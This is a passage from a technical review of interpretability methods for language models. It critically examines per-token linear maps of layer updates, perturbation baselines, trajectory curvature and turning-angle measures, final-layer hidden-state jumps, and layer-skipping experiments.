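The full update is the sum of the per-token part and the remainder. Yoo measures the remainder by its relative error, which is the remainder's length divided by the length of the next hidden state.

To test whether the remainder matters, Yoo replaces h_(l+1) with T(h_l) and runs the later layers on the result. This deletes the remainder and keeps the map's prediction. The KL divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities measures the effect on the output.

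The best type of map varied between models. Diagonal maps worked well for DistilGPT2, while the larger Pythia models gained considerably from low-rank maps. In Pythia-70M, the error fell as Yoo raised the rank, and the fits became more stable with more neighbours.

### Fitting a map to 64 neighbours

The smallest Pythia model has hidden states with 512 entries. An unrestricted matrix has 512 free weights for each entry it predicts, but the 64 neighbours provide only 64 equations to determine them. If the 64 hidden states are linearly independent, infinitely many matrices reproduce all 64 outputs exactly, so a perfect fit to the neighbours gives no information about the layer.

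It therefore matters whether the tested token belongs to its own neighbourhood. A hidden state has a cosine of 1 with itself, so a search that doesn't exclude it will return it first. An unrestricted matrix would then predict its next hidden state perfectly and leave no remainder. Yoo's linear maps had a mean relative error of 0.41, so this can't have been the usual case. Either the search excluded the tested token, as it would if neighbours came only from the training texts, or the restrictions on the maps prevented an exact fit. A diagonal map has only one weight per entry, so it generally can't fit 64 neighbours exactly. A low-rank map can come much closer, because the standard least-squares solution for 64 examples, the one with the smallest weights, has a rank of at most 64 and already meets a rank limit of 64.

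Excluding the tested token creates a different problem, because the standard solution maps to zero every direction that the 64 neighbours don't span. Suppose that 17% of a hidden state's squared length lies in such directions, that the layer adds nothing, and that the map is otherwise perfect. The skip connection copies the whole hidden state forward, but the map drops the part in those directions, so the relative error is √0.17, or about 0.41. The entire remainder is then a part of the token's own hidden state that the layer left unchanged. Deleting it might well change the output, even though the layer moved no information between tokens and computed nothing nonlinear.

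This example is hypothetical, but Yoo's errors are large enough to make it a concern. A relative error of 0.41 leaves about 17% of the squared length unexplained, whereas the single matrices that Razzhigaev and colleagues fitted to all tokens typically missed about 1% of the variance. The models and measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but maps tailored to similar hidden states should do better than a single matrix. Fitting T to the update instead of the next hidden state would avoid the problem, because the skip connection would then supply the copy.

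Using too many neighbours can also cause errors if the layer treats them differently. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) computed exact Jacobians for Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, at one random position in each of 200 texts. In the first layer, Jacobians from different texts had a mean cosine of only 0.033. The mean had risen to 0.161 by layer 32 and to 0.537 by layer 56. So in the early layers, a token's response to a small change depends heavily on its context. Yoo's neighbours resemble one another more than random tokens do, but a single map may still average over quite different responses.

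### How the method shapes the directions

Yoo finds that the full update points in almost the same direction as the fitted update in both Transformers and Mamba models, while the remainder is more than 60 degrees away from the fitted update. Yoo takes the absolute value of each cosine, so opposite directions count as aligned. Yoo infers that the remainder is a geometrically distinct component and more than a small correction.

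Large angles are normal in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.044, and about 95% of the angles fall between 85 and 95 degrees. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports measurements from Qwen3-4B, where random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with the direction under study.

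An angle of 60 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.5, which is more than 11 of these standard deviations from 0. A remainder at that angle is much more closely aligned with the fitted update than a random vector would be. Real hidden states are spread less evenly across directions, so larger cosines arise by chance. In Llama, as described earlier, their standard deviation was about twice the value for an even spread. Even so, an angle above 60 degrees is weak evidence that the remainder is a separate kind of component.

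Least squares also separates the remainder from the fitted update by construction. At the best unrestricted matrix, the remainders at the fitted points satisfy

Σ r h_lᵀ = 0

because otherwise a small change to the matrix would reduce the error. It follows that the inner products r·h_l sum to zero, as do the inner products r·T(h_l), and so do those between the remainder and the fitted update. This is true of any data, including pure noise. The condition concerns only the sum, so individual tokens can still have positive or negative cosines, and the absolute values needn't average to zero. It also doesn't bind tokens outside the fit, although a map that generalises well will roughly preserve it there.

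Yoo's other geometric measure is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the top one, four or eight left singular vectors of T, which are the directions in which T produces its largest outputs. The share was close to 1 for the full and fitted updates and much lower for the remainder. For k directions in a d-dimensional space, a random vector's expected share is k/d, or 1.6% for eight directions out of 512. In the Mamba-2 experiment, 16 shared output directions captured 66.3% of the Jacobians' squared size at layer 0, against about 0.6% for random directions. Most vectors should therefore have a low share, so the high share for the updates is more surprising than the low share for the remainder.

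The method affects the result here too. Suppose a matrix fits all 64 neighbours exactly, and the analyst then reduces it to its eight strongest output directions. The remainder on those neighbours lies entirely outside the eight directions, so its share in them is exactly 0, and only tokens left out of the fit can provide evidence about the layer. Repeating the procedure with the outputs randomly reassigned among the inputs would also help, since any pattern that remains can't come from the layer.

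The high shares for the updates may also be weak evidence of what the layer contributes. A layer's contributions in Llama occupy hundreds of dimensions across all tokens, but eight directions can suffice within a neighbourhood because its tokens resemble one another and each neighbourhood has its own map. However, hidden states share a large common component, and a map fitted to similar states will produce mostly their average output, so its strongest direction is close to that average. An update can then point along this direction just because the layer lengthens the hidden state.

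The close agreement between the full and fitted updates needs its own baseline, because both subtract the same h_l. If h_l, h_(l+1) and T(h_l) are perpendicular to one another and equally long, the map has no predictive value, yet the cosine between the two updates is 0.5. If the vectors are still perpendicular but h_l is three times as long as the other two, the cosine is 0.9.

### Can an error of 0.41 go with near-perfect alignment?

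Since the full update is the sum of the fitted update and the remainder, the three vectors form a triangle. Let θ be the angle between the full and fitted updates, and φ the angle between the remainder and the fitted update. The law of sines gives

|r| / |Δ_full| = sin θ / sin φ

Suppose near-perfect alignment means a cosine of 0.99, so that sin θ is 0.14, and φ is at least 60 degrees. The remainder is then at most 16% as long as the full update. If the remainder is also 0.41 times as long as the next hidden state, the full update must be at least 2.5 times as long as that state, so the layer must shrink the hidden state from at least 1.5 times its final length. With a cosine of 0.95, the update would still have to be longer than the next hidden state.

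Typical updates are much shorter. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) divided the length of each update by the length of the resulting hidden state, the same denominator as in the relative error. The mean ratio was 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 0.29 to 0.37 in models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 in a 64-layer model. If the ratio were 0.54, the relative error 0.41 and the remainder perpendicular to the fitted update, the cosine between the full and fitted updates would be 0.65, an angle of 49 degrees, which is far from near-perfect alignment.

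These ratios are also the relative errors that simple copying would have, because if T returns its input unchanged, the remainder is the full update. Copying would have an error of about 0.54 in Pythia-160M, so a map with an error of 0.41 there would explain roughly 42% of the update's squared length. In a model with 32 to 40 layers, copying would beat a map with an error of 0.41. Yoo's models are smaller and have fewer layers, so their updates are probably longer, but the comparison requires each model's own ratios.

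The error and the alignment could both be correct if they describe different layers, models or types of map. The choice of layers matters especially. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* omits the first quarter of the layers and the last layer from its plots, because the first few and final layers contribute so much more than the others that differences elsewhere would be invisible. DistilGPT2 and Pythia-70M have only six layers each, so the first and last could dominate any average that includes them.

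The last layer can also be misleading because many models normalise the final hidden state before computing their predictions, which can shorten it greatly. Recording the state after normalisation then produces a very long update that points mostly along −h_l. Almost any map would appear well aligned with that update, even with a large relative error. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* avoided this by recording the last hidden state before the final normalisation. It also found that the average length of hidden states rose across the layers of its models, so updates 2.5 times as long as the hidden states they produce are implausible for most layers. An alignment score is therefore informative only alongside the relative error and the update's length for the same layer.

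### Fitting error and output change

The main evidence that the remainder matters is that relative error correlates with the KL divergence after substitution. Yoo measured this across the tested cases with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the cases in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in the Pythia models, 0.865 in Mamba-370M, 0.605 in Mamba-130M and only 0.321 in DistilGPT2. Some results for larger models reached 0.95.

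DistilGPT2's low value might reflect the very uneven variance that Salfati found in GPT-2's hidden states. In such a model, a few entries can determine the length of an error without affecting the output much. Yoo's paper doesn't establish whether this explains the result.

Yoo also compared linear maps with small MLPs in regimes of low, middle and high error. Relative error, KL divergence and Spearman's correlation (ρ) were:

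| Regime | Linear: error | Linear: KL | Linear: ρ | MLP: error | MLP: KL | MLP: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 0.18* | 0.00061 | 0.80 | about 0.26* | 0.00130 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.00273 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.00188 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.00750 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.00253 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.00363 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00191 | 0.73 |

*Calculated from the other errors in the column, assuming regimes of equal size. The KL averages fit this assumption.

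For linear maps, the correlation was 0.82 over all cases but 0.06 in the high-error regime. The size of the error therefore barely predicts how much the output changes in the cases where the maps fail most, which are also the cases where a large remainder would be most interesting.

Pooling tokens across layers can produce a high correlation even when there is none within any layer. Suppose three layers have equally many tokens, and every token in the second layer has a larger error and a larger KL divergence than every token in the first, as does every token in the third compared with the second. If error and KL are unrelated within each layer, the pooled rank correlation is 1 − 1/3², or 0.89, due entirely to differences between layers. This is higher than Yoo's 0.82.

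Such differences are likely when one correlation combines results from several layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which is equivalent to replacing each skipped layer with a copying map. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions more than skipping one in the second half. Errors of the same size may therefore have different effects depending on the layer where they enter.

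However, splitting cases by error lowers the correlation within each group because the errors in a group are more alike. If error and KL followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of about 0.82, dividing the cases into thirds by error would give correlations of roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. Yoo's values were 0.80, 0.59 and 0.06. The narrower range of errors could easily explain a moderate fall in the high-error regime, but not a value near zero, so the relationship between error and KL seems to be different there.

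Even a strong correlation within every regime wouldn't show that the remainder is special. KL divergence is zero when the output doesn't change and can't be negative, so for a small error ε it grows with the square of the error's size. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a study of compressing lookup tables inside language models, uses this approximation:

KL ≈ ½ εᵀ H ε

where the matrix H describes how sensitive the output is to errors in each direction. Doubling an error quadruples its effect. If someone added random noise of varying length to hidden states, the longer noise would usually change the output more, and the rank correlation could be high.

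Yoo's averages for linear maps agree closely with this rule. From the low to the high regime, the mean error rises by a factor of about 3.4, while its square and the KL divergence both rise by a factor of 12. Dividing KL by the squared error gives about 0.019, 0.015 and 0.020 for the three regimes. This is a rough calculation on rounded averages, but it leaves little for a special property of the remainder to explain.

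How much a substitution changes the output depends on more than the size of its error. The MLPs had a slightly larger mean error than the linear maps, 0.43 against 0.41, but their substitutions changed the output only about half as much. In the high-error regime, their error was 8% smaller, which would reduce KL by about 15% under the quadratic rule, but KL was actually 66% lower. The MLPs apparently capture something the output depends on that the linear maps miss, without getting much closer to the next hidden state overall. Since these MLPs still process each token separately, at least part of the linear maps' remainder is nonlinear processing within a token.

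The output changes are also tiny in absolute terms, averaging below 0.004. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* replaced hidden states in four of the same Pythia models with reconstructions that missed 8% to 11% of the variance, and the models' prediction loss rose by 0.40 to 0.57. Although loss and KL are different measures, the average increase in loss equals the KL divergence when a model's probabilities are accurate, so the hundredfold gap needs an explanation. Yoo's test may have replaced a single token and averaged KL over the whole text. If so, a mean of 0.0036 over 192 positions could include a divergence of up to 0.70 at one of them.

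### Perturbations of equal size

To test whether the remainder's direction matters, and not only its size, one can measure KL for each token after deleting the remainder, and again after moving the original h_(l+1) the same distance in a random direction. If the remainder carries functionally important computation, deleting it should increase KL more than the random move does. Yoo's paper lacks this control, but researchers have used it for similar questions.

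*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined 72 cases in which changes to the input had made a model fail. For each case, it subtracted the failing hidden state at layer 54 from the one for the unchanged input. Adding half of this difference to the failing hidden state corrected 51.4% of the failures. Random vectors of the same length corrected 2.8%, and random vectors perpendicular to the difference corrected 1.6%, with eight random draws of each kind per case. The lengths matched to within 0.1%, so the gap must come from direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used a similar control. Pushing hidden states along the direction under study systematically changed whether the model declined to answer, but pushing them along random directions didn't, although the random-direction check relied on a single run.

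Random directions can be too weak a baseline, however, as research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) showed. These networks approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Like Yoo's maps, they leave an error, and researchers test its importance by replacing the original state with the approximation. The errors seemed surprisingly harmful because they changed the output much more than random vectors of the same length did.

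*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that much of this difference came from the choice of random vectors. Vectors drawn uniformly from all directions lie mostly along directions in which real hidden states hardly vary, and the model responds weakly to them. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of artificial hidden states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction. They also tried differences between two real hidden states from elsewhere in the data. They tested these directions in GPT-2 small on about two million tokens.

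With either of the more realistic baselines, SAE errors no longer looked exceptional. At layer 6, they changed the output about as much as the covariance-matched vectors did, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. Yoo's remainder might likewise do much more damage than evenly distributed noise only because it lies in directions where hidden states normally vary. Ruling this out would require a covariance-matched control.

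Lee and Heimersheim found another flaw in an earlier baseline that is relevant to Yoo's test. The baseline moved a hidden state x towards a different one, x′, along the direction x′ − x, and so subtracted part of x. These perturbations changed the output more than differences between two unrelated hidden states did. A map fitted to 64 neighbours may also remove part of the original hidden state, the part outside the directions those neighbours span. An extra control could remove a random piece of h_l with the same length as the remainder, to show how much damage comes from losing part of the token's own hidden state.

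Researchers sometimes match perturbations by their effect instead of their length. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what models can report about their own computation, argues that a random vector of equal length is too weak a control because it does less damage downstream, so it adjusts the random vector's length until both interventions change the output equally. This matching makes sense for that paper's question but wouldn't work for Yoo's, because it would equalise the quantity Yoo wants to compare.

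The direction of an error doesn't always make a large difference. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* added errors of equal squared length to vectors that a Qwen model looks up from a table. Errors in the 16 directions to which the next matrix was most sensitive changed that matrix's output 1.6 times as much as errors in the 16 least sensitive directions, but produced only 0.92 times as much KL. A large change inside the model can shrink before it reaches the output. These errors were added to looked-up vectors, not whole hidden states, so the ratio may not carry over to Yoo's models.

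The quadratic rule may fail for errors as large as Yoo's. Lee and Heimersheim found that KL typically stayed low for short perturbations and then rose roughly in a straight line. *Activation plateaus* describes outputs that barely change over most of the path between two hidden states and then change abruptly. Two errors of nearly equal length could therefore have very different effects if only one passes the point where the output starts to change quickly. This might contribute to the near-zero correlation in Yoo's high-error regime. A fair test of the remainder would scale it and each control to several lengths and compare the full curves of KL against length.

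### What the remainder can contain

The remainder can contain information from other tokens, nonlinear processing that the chosen map can't represent, or other structured computation, so Yoo doesn't claim that it isolates a single mechanism. Yoo also treats the remainder as relative to the type of map, because a more flexible map can absorb part of what a simpler one leaves over. Yoo warns that a better fit isn't always more useful, since it may weaken the relationship between the size of the remainder and the output.

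In particular, the remainder isn't the output of attention or of a state-space component. The MLP in a Transformer layer treats every token separately, but a linear map can still fail to reproduce its effect. The earlier example layer that adds 0.1·xy reads only the token's own hidden state, yet a single linear map would leave the product entirely in the remainder. A fitted map can also absorb part of what attention does. If an attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every token in a neighbourhood, a linear map can reproduce that vector from the component the tokens' hidden states share. After the early layers, a token's hidden state also reflects the words before it, so its neighbours are likely to come from similar contexts and may receive similar contributions from attention.

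Yoo thus divides an update into a per-token part and a remainder according to what the fitted map can predict. Changing the neighbourhood can shift this division as much as changing the type of map. For example, xy is approximately x + y − 1 near the point (1, 1). Given a constant component to supply the −1, a linear map fitted only to hidden states near that point would predict the product well, and most of the remainder would disappear even though the layer's computation had not changed.

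Part of a remainder may be predictable from the token's own hidden state. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested this for SAE errors and found that a linear prediction from the original hidden state recovered about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. The same test would suit Yoo's remainder. If a single matrix, fitted to training tokens and tested on others, predicted much of r from h_l, that part couldn't be evidence of interaction between tokens. It would only show that the local maps had missed a linear dependence on h_l.

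*On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models* takes a more direct approach by varying the words around a target word while keeping the target and the structure of its sentence fixed. It splits each of the target's updates into a per-token part and a remainder, much as Yoo does. Differences between categories of surrounding words appeared more strongly in the remainder than in the full update. Because the target word stayed the same, those differences must have come from the context, which supports the idea that the remainder carries information from other tokens.

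The same study then added remainder directions for particular categories to the models' hidden states. This shifted the outputs towards the corresponding category, and stronger interventions produced larger shifts. Directions taken from full updates were less precise and sometimes had the opposite effect. The experiments covered Pythia, LLaMA and Mamba models with 160 million to 70 billion parameters, a much wider range than Yoo's. These interventions are better evidence of a causal role than a correlation between error and KL, because they have a predicted direction as well as a size. However, the selective effects appeared where the experiment had cleanly isolated the influence of context, so they don't establish how much of the remainder on ordinary text comes from other tokens.

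## How far each layer moves a token, and how the path bends

Researchers can record a token's hidden states h_0, h_1, …, h_L and treat them as points on a path, rather than fit a map that predicts where a layer will send the token. Measuring the path's length and bends requires no training or labels, and some researchers use these measures as inputs to classifiers that detect wrong answers. The measures are hard to interpret because they depend on how the model scales its hidden states and how the analyst combines tokens. The best evidence that any of them matters comes from an experiment that changed one during training, but the effect on performance was small.

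### Four measures of a path

Write Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l for a layer's update. The step length is |Δ_l|, and the total length is the sum of all the step lengths. The turning angle is the angle between one update and the next:

θ_l = arccos(Δ_l · Δ_(l+1) / (|Δ_l| |Δ_(l+1)|))

It is 0 degrees if the next layer continues in the same direction and 180 degrees if it reverses. The length-to-chord ratio divides the total length by the straight-line distance between the two ends of the path:

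R = Σ|Δ_l| / |h_L − h_0|

A straight path has a ratio of 1, and a winding one has a higher ratio.

For example, suppose that hidden states have two entries and that three layers move a token from (1, 0) to (4, 0), then to (4, 4), then to (7, 8):

| Step | Update | Length | Turn before the next update | Cosine between the two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 90° | 1 |
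| (4, 0) to (4, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 | 37° | 0.71 |
| (4, 4) to (7, 8) | (3, 4) | 5 | – | 0.998 |

The path is 12 long and its ends are 10 apart, so the ratio of length to distance is 1.2. The mean turning angle is 63 degrees, or 1.11 radians. The last layer takes the longest step, yet the cosine between its input and output is almost 1 because the step points nearly straight away from the origin. Turning angles compare two updates, while cosines between successive states compare two positions, so the same layer can look very different under the two measures.

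Some papers use "curvature" to describe how a path bends from token to token, rather than from layer to layer as here. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, computes angles between the differences of successive tokens' hidden states at a single layer.

Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a path made of random updates turns by about 90 degrees at every layer. If its N steps are equally long, its length-to-chord ratio is about √N, or 3.46 for 12 layers. In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) compared real paths with random ones that had the same step lengths. They followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences through 12 text encoders, including several versions of BERT. The real paths had a higher ratio than the random ones in every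 model. The ratios were 5.29 for real paths and 3.42 for random ones in the 12-layer BERT, and 10.07 and 4.72 in the 24-layer one.

Di Sipio and colleagues interpret this winding as evidence that the space of representations is curved, by analogy with general relativity. Normalisation is a simpler explanation. BERT rescales each hidden state after every addition, which keeps the states at similar lengths. Suppose every state has length 1 and each layer moves it in a new random direction, with a cosine of 0.9 between successive states. After 12 layers, the path is 5.4 long but its ends are only 1.2 apart, because the states must stay on a sphere. The ratio is 4.5, well above 3.46, even though the directions are random and the space is flat.

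The turning angles are better evidence that the updates aren't random. In the 24-layer BERT, 527 of 2,300 angles were below 80 degrees and 106 were above 100, whereas the random paths had almost no angles outside the range of 80 to 100 degrees. However, the random updates were spread evenly over all dimensions, while real updates cluster in fewer. In the 12-layer BERT, only 45 of 1,100 angles fell outside the range, and this clustering could explain some of the excess over the random paths. It could hardly explain the much larger excess in the 24-layer model.

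### Rescaling and outlier dimensions

Since pre-norm layers read a rescaled copy of the hidden state, the analyst must choose between the path of the raw states and the path of the rescaled ones. If every state in the three-step example is scaled to length 1, the steps become 0, 0.77 and 0.07 long. The last step, previously the longest, is now a small fraction of the path, and the first turning angle is undefined because the first step has length 0. The raw path reflects what the layers add to the hidden state, while the rescaled path is closer to what the next layer reads, though not identical, because normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

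A few entries with unusually large values can also dominate both lengths and angles. Suppose two successive updates are perpendicular and have length 1 when one outlier entry is ignored, and both add 3 to that entry. Each update is then 3.2 long and the angle between them is 26 degrees, so the path looks nearly straight. If the second update subtracts 3 from that entry instead, the angle is 154 degrees and the path appears to double back. Salfati's finding that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after one early layer suggests this is a practical concern. One check is to standardise the entries, or leave out the largest ones, and see whether the result still holds.

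Recording the last hidden state after the final normalisation, which can inflate the last update, also changes the last turning angle.

### The jump in the last layer

Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, avoid the problem of length by measuring only direction. Their displacement for layer l simplifies to

Ψ_l = (1 − cos(h_(l−1), h_l)) / 2

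It ranges from 0, for an unchanged direction, to 1, for a reversed one. They define h_L as the state before the final normalisation. Their jump rate adds up the increases in displacement from layer l to the last layer, L:

ζ_l = 100 × Σ max(0, Ψ_k − Ψ_(k−1)), summed over k = l, …, L

For the last layer alone, this is 100 times the amount by which its displacement exceeds the previous layer's.

Shibata and colleagues measured eight open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, on 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Most middle layers had displacements below 0.1. The jump rate at the last layer ranged from 0.48 to 22.2. Including the second-to-last layer raised the lowest rate to 12.7, so that model's jump came one layer earlier. In one row of their results, the rate falls slightly as more layers are included. Each layer can only add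 zero or a positive amount to the rate, so at least one value in that row must be wrong.

One of the models, LayerSkip, showed the jump even though its training also teaches the middle layers to predict the next token, so the jump doesn't arise just because the last layer is the only one trained to produce predictions. The jump grows during training. In Pythia 1B, the jump rate rose from 1.03 a fifth of the way through pretraining to 11.2 at the end, and in OLMo 7B it rose from 4.94 to 10.3. Shibata and colleagues also trained two 170-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, using different batch sizes. The jump rate was 1.93 in the model trained with 20,000 updates and 7.24 in the one trained with 200,000.

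These measurements can't establish whether the jump is harmful. Shibata and colleagues suspect that the middle layers contribute too little, leaving too much of the computation to the last one. But the last layer might have to turn the hidden state sharply to prepare it for the output step, in which case suppressing the jump would make the model worse. Comparing existing models wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because models with different jumps also differ in their data, depth and length of training. An experiment that changes the size of the jump during training can keep all of these fixed.

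They therefore trained pairs of Llama-type models from scratch, one with the usual loss and the other with an added penalty:

L = L_CE + λ Σ w_l Ψ_l

L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The weights w_l add up to 1, and α controls how strongly they favour late layers. All layers have equal weight at α = 0, while the last layer has about 63% of the total at α = 1. Penalising only the last layer didn't work, because the jump moved to the layer before it.

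With α = 1, the jump rate fell to zero at all three model sizes, from 7.24, 5.42 and 5.21. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 47.5% to 48.5% in the 170-million-parameter model, from 55.8% to 56.2% at 1 billion parameters and from 60.2% to 60.8% at 3.4 billion. In the largest model, the last layer's mean displacement fell from 0.076 to 0.002, which means it turned the hidden state by about 5 degrees instead of 32. Most of the first 26 of its 30 layers turned the state slightly further than they did without the penalty. Shibata and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions of this model to follow instructions. GPT-4's average rating of the answers was 4.67 for the model with the penalty and 4.28 for the other.

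The experiment is good evidence that a model can do without the jump, but weaker evidence that the jump hurt performance, because accuracy didn't consistently rise as the jump shrank. In the smallest model, the uniform penalty (α = 0) raised average accuracy to 48.3%, most of the total gain, while leaving a small jump of 0.84. Setting α to 0.3 or 0.5 removed the jump completely, but accuracy was only 48.0%.

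Apart from a constant factor, the uniform penalty is the same regulariser that Razzhigaev and colleagues used, and it also raised the scores of small models in their work. Both groups may have found a modest benefit from penalising how much each layer turns the hidden state, with no special role for the last layer. Shibata and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, but the largest model got worse on three of the nine tests.

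### What later layers add, and what happens without them

Even a layer that barely turns the hidden state may matter to later layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examined this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. It first measured the cosine between each layer's contribution and the residual stream the layer reads from. The first layer's contribution was nearly perpendicular to the stream. The cosine was then mostly positive for a few layers, but tended to be negative for the rest of the first half, meaning that those layers opposed the stream. Near the middle, the cosine became positive, and later layers mostly reinforced the stream. At the same depth, contributions became much shorter relative to the stream, especially those of attention, and they grew again only in the last few layers.

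The cosine can miss part of what a layer does. A layer that strengthens one feature and erases another of equal size has a cosine near zero, just like a layer that writes something new. A layer that reinforces the stream may also write a new feature, which the positive cosine wouldn't show.

The study's layer-skipping experiment is a more direct test. After skipping one layer, it compared each later layer's normal update Δ_l with the altered one, Δ′_l:

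relative change = |Δ_l − Δ′_l| / |Δ_l|

The reported effect of skipping a layer is the largest over all tokens and prompts, in case some layers matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the updates made by later layers little, but it affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore seem to make useful changes that depend little on one another.

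In a variant, the study skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Except for a few near the top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens. This suggests that these layers mainly refine the prediction at the current token and don't compute intermediate results for later ones. The logit lens supports this, since its predictions begin to approach the model's final output at about the same depth.

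The study measured depth of processing as an average layer number, weighted by how much skipping each layer affected later tokens. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. But the study used only 20 examples per level. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, so the fixed depth may result partly from training on general text, not only from the Transformer's design.

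*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses these observations to measure a model's effective depth. One definition is the layer where the average cosine changes from negative to positive. Two others use the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence of the lens's output from the final output falls below half the maximum, and the other is the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the model's by more than 0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, so one model can have several effective depths.

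*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping test on models of protein sequences and found that, as in language models, skipping late layers generally changed later computation little. This pattern became stronger as models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. Models that don't generate sequences from left to right also had a region of early layers with weak effects, so part of the pattern may depend on how a model is trained.

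The damage from skipping a layer can also differ from what the layer normally contributes. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of Transformers for tabular data, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) review earlier experiments on language models in which deleting or swapping layers did the most damage near the beginning and end of the model, while the middle was robust. They caution that later layers can compensate for a missing one. A small effect from skipping one layer is therefore weak evidence that it normally does little, and skipping many at once may do far more harm than the separate effects suggest.

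### Turning angles on reasoning prompts

Even if harder problems don't use more layers, they might produce more winding paths. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report that they do. They used GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and wrote 150 prompts in five families of 30. For each prompt, they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at every layer and computed the path of this average. The mean turning angles, in radians, were:

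| Prompt family | Example | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Analogies | "king is to queen as man is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Members of a category | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Wording changes | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

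Pandey and colleagues suggest that turning angles measure how much computation a task requires, without labels or a probe. But the prompt families differ in much more than reasoning, since the reasoning prompts are longer, contain complete sentences and have more punctuation. The table also casts doubt on the suggestion, because the angles for the "eagle" and "a small cat" families differ by 0.20 to 0.25 radians even though neither prompt requires reasoning. This is nearly half the gap between reasoning and wording changes.

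Sentence structure can also affect the shape of the path. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) found that a language model's hidden states follow straighter paths at the ends of sentences. This effect would tend to reduce the angles for the reasoning prompts, so it can't explain why they are high. Still, prompts need to have similar grammar for a fair comparison of their path shapes.

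The controls don't resolve this problem. When Pandey and colleagues gave the models random weights, the differences between families shrank to less than 0.05 radians, so the effect depends on training. However, a trained model also responds to length, punctuation and grammar. Shuffling the layers removed the path structure, but it would have done so whatever had caused the differences. Two further controls, random category labels and other plotting methods, concern the clustering of related prompts and the figures, respectively. A better control would compare reasoning prompts with prompts of the same length and sentence form that require no inference.

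Averaging over tokens makes the angles harder to interpret. The reasoning angles of 0.71 to 0.83 radians are only 41 to 48 degrees, while Di Sipio and colleagues measured mostly 80 to 100 degrees for single words in the 12-layer BERT. The models differ, but averaging alone can reduce angles considerably. Suppose each token's update consists of a part shared by all tokens and layers, and an equally long individual part that is perpendicular to all the other parts. Successive updates of a single token are then 60 degrees apart. Averaging over ten tokens shrinks the individual parts relative to the shared one, which reduces the angle to 25 degrees.

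In this example, longer prompts have smaller angles, the opposite of what Pandey and colleagues found. Outliers could shift the result in either direction, because many models give the first token of a text extremely large values in a few entries, and that token makes up a larger share of the average in a short prompt. Pandey and colleagues also used Hugging Face software, which returns the last hidden state of these models after the final normalisation. This changes the last step and the last angle.

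Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that all their findings are observational. They did not change a path's shape and check whether the model's answers changed, so their results don't show that bending has any role in reasoning.

### Ambiguous words in late layers

Pandey and colleagues also report that the two senses of an ambiguous word move steadily apart with depth. For 15 pairs of sentences, such as ones about a river bank and a savings bank, the distance between the representations in GPT-2 rose from 0.11 at the input to 0.67 at the last layer. They report a 5.6-fold increase, although these rounded values give 6.1. The distance grew 4.9-fold in TinyLlama and 5.1-fold in Qwen2.5, compared with 1.1-fold for pairs without an ambiguous word.

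The figure caption for this result gives a factor of 6.5 "in mock data", but its distances, 0.103 and 0.666, are almost the same as the GPT-2 distances in the text. It is unclear whether the figure shows real measurements, so the result needs an independent run of the released code before anyone relies on it.

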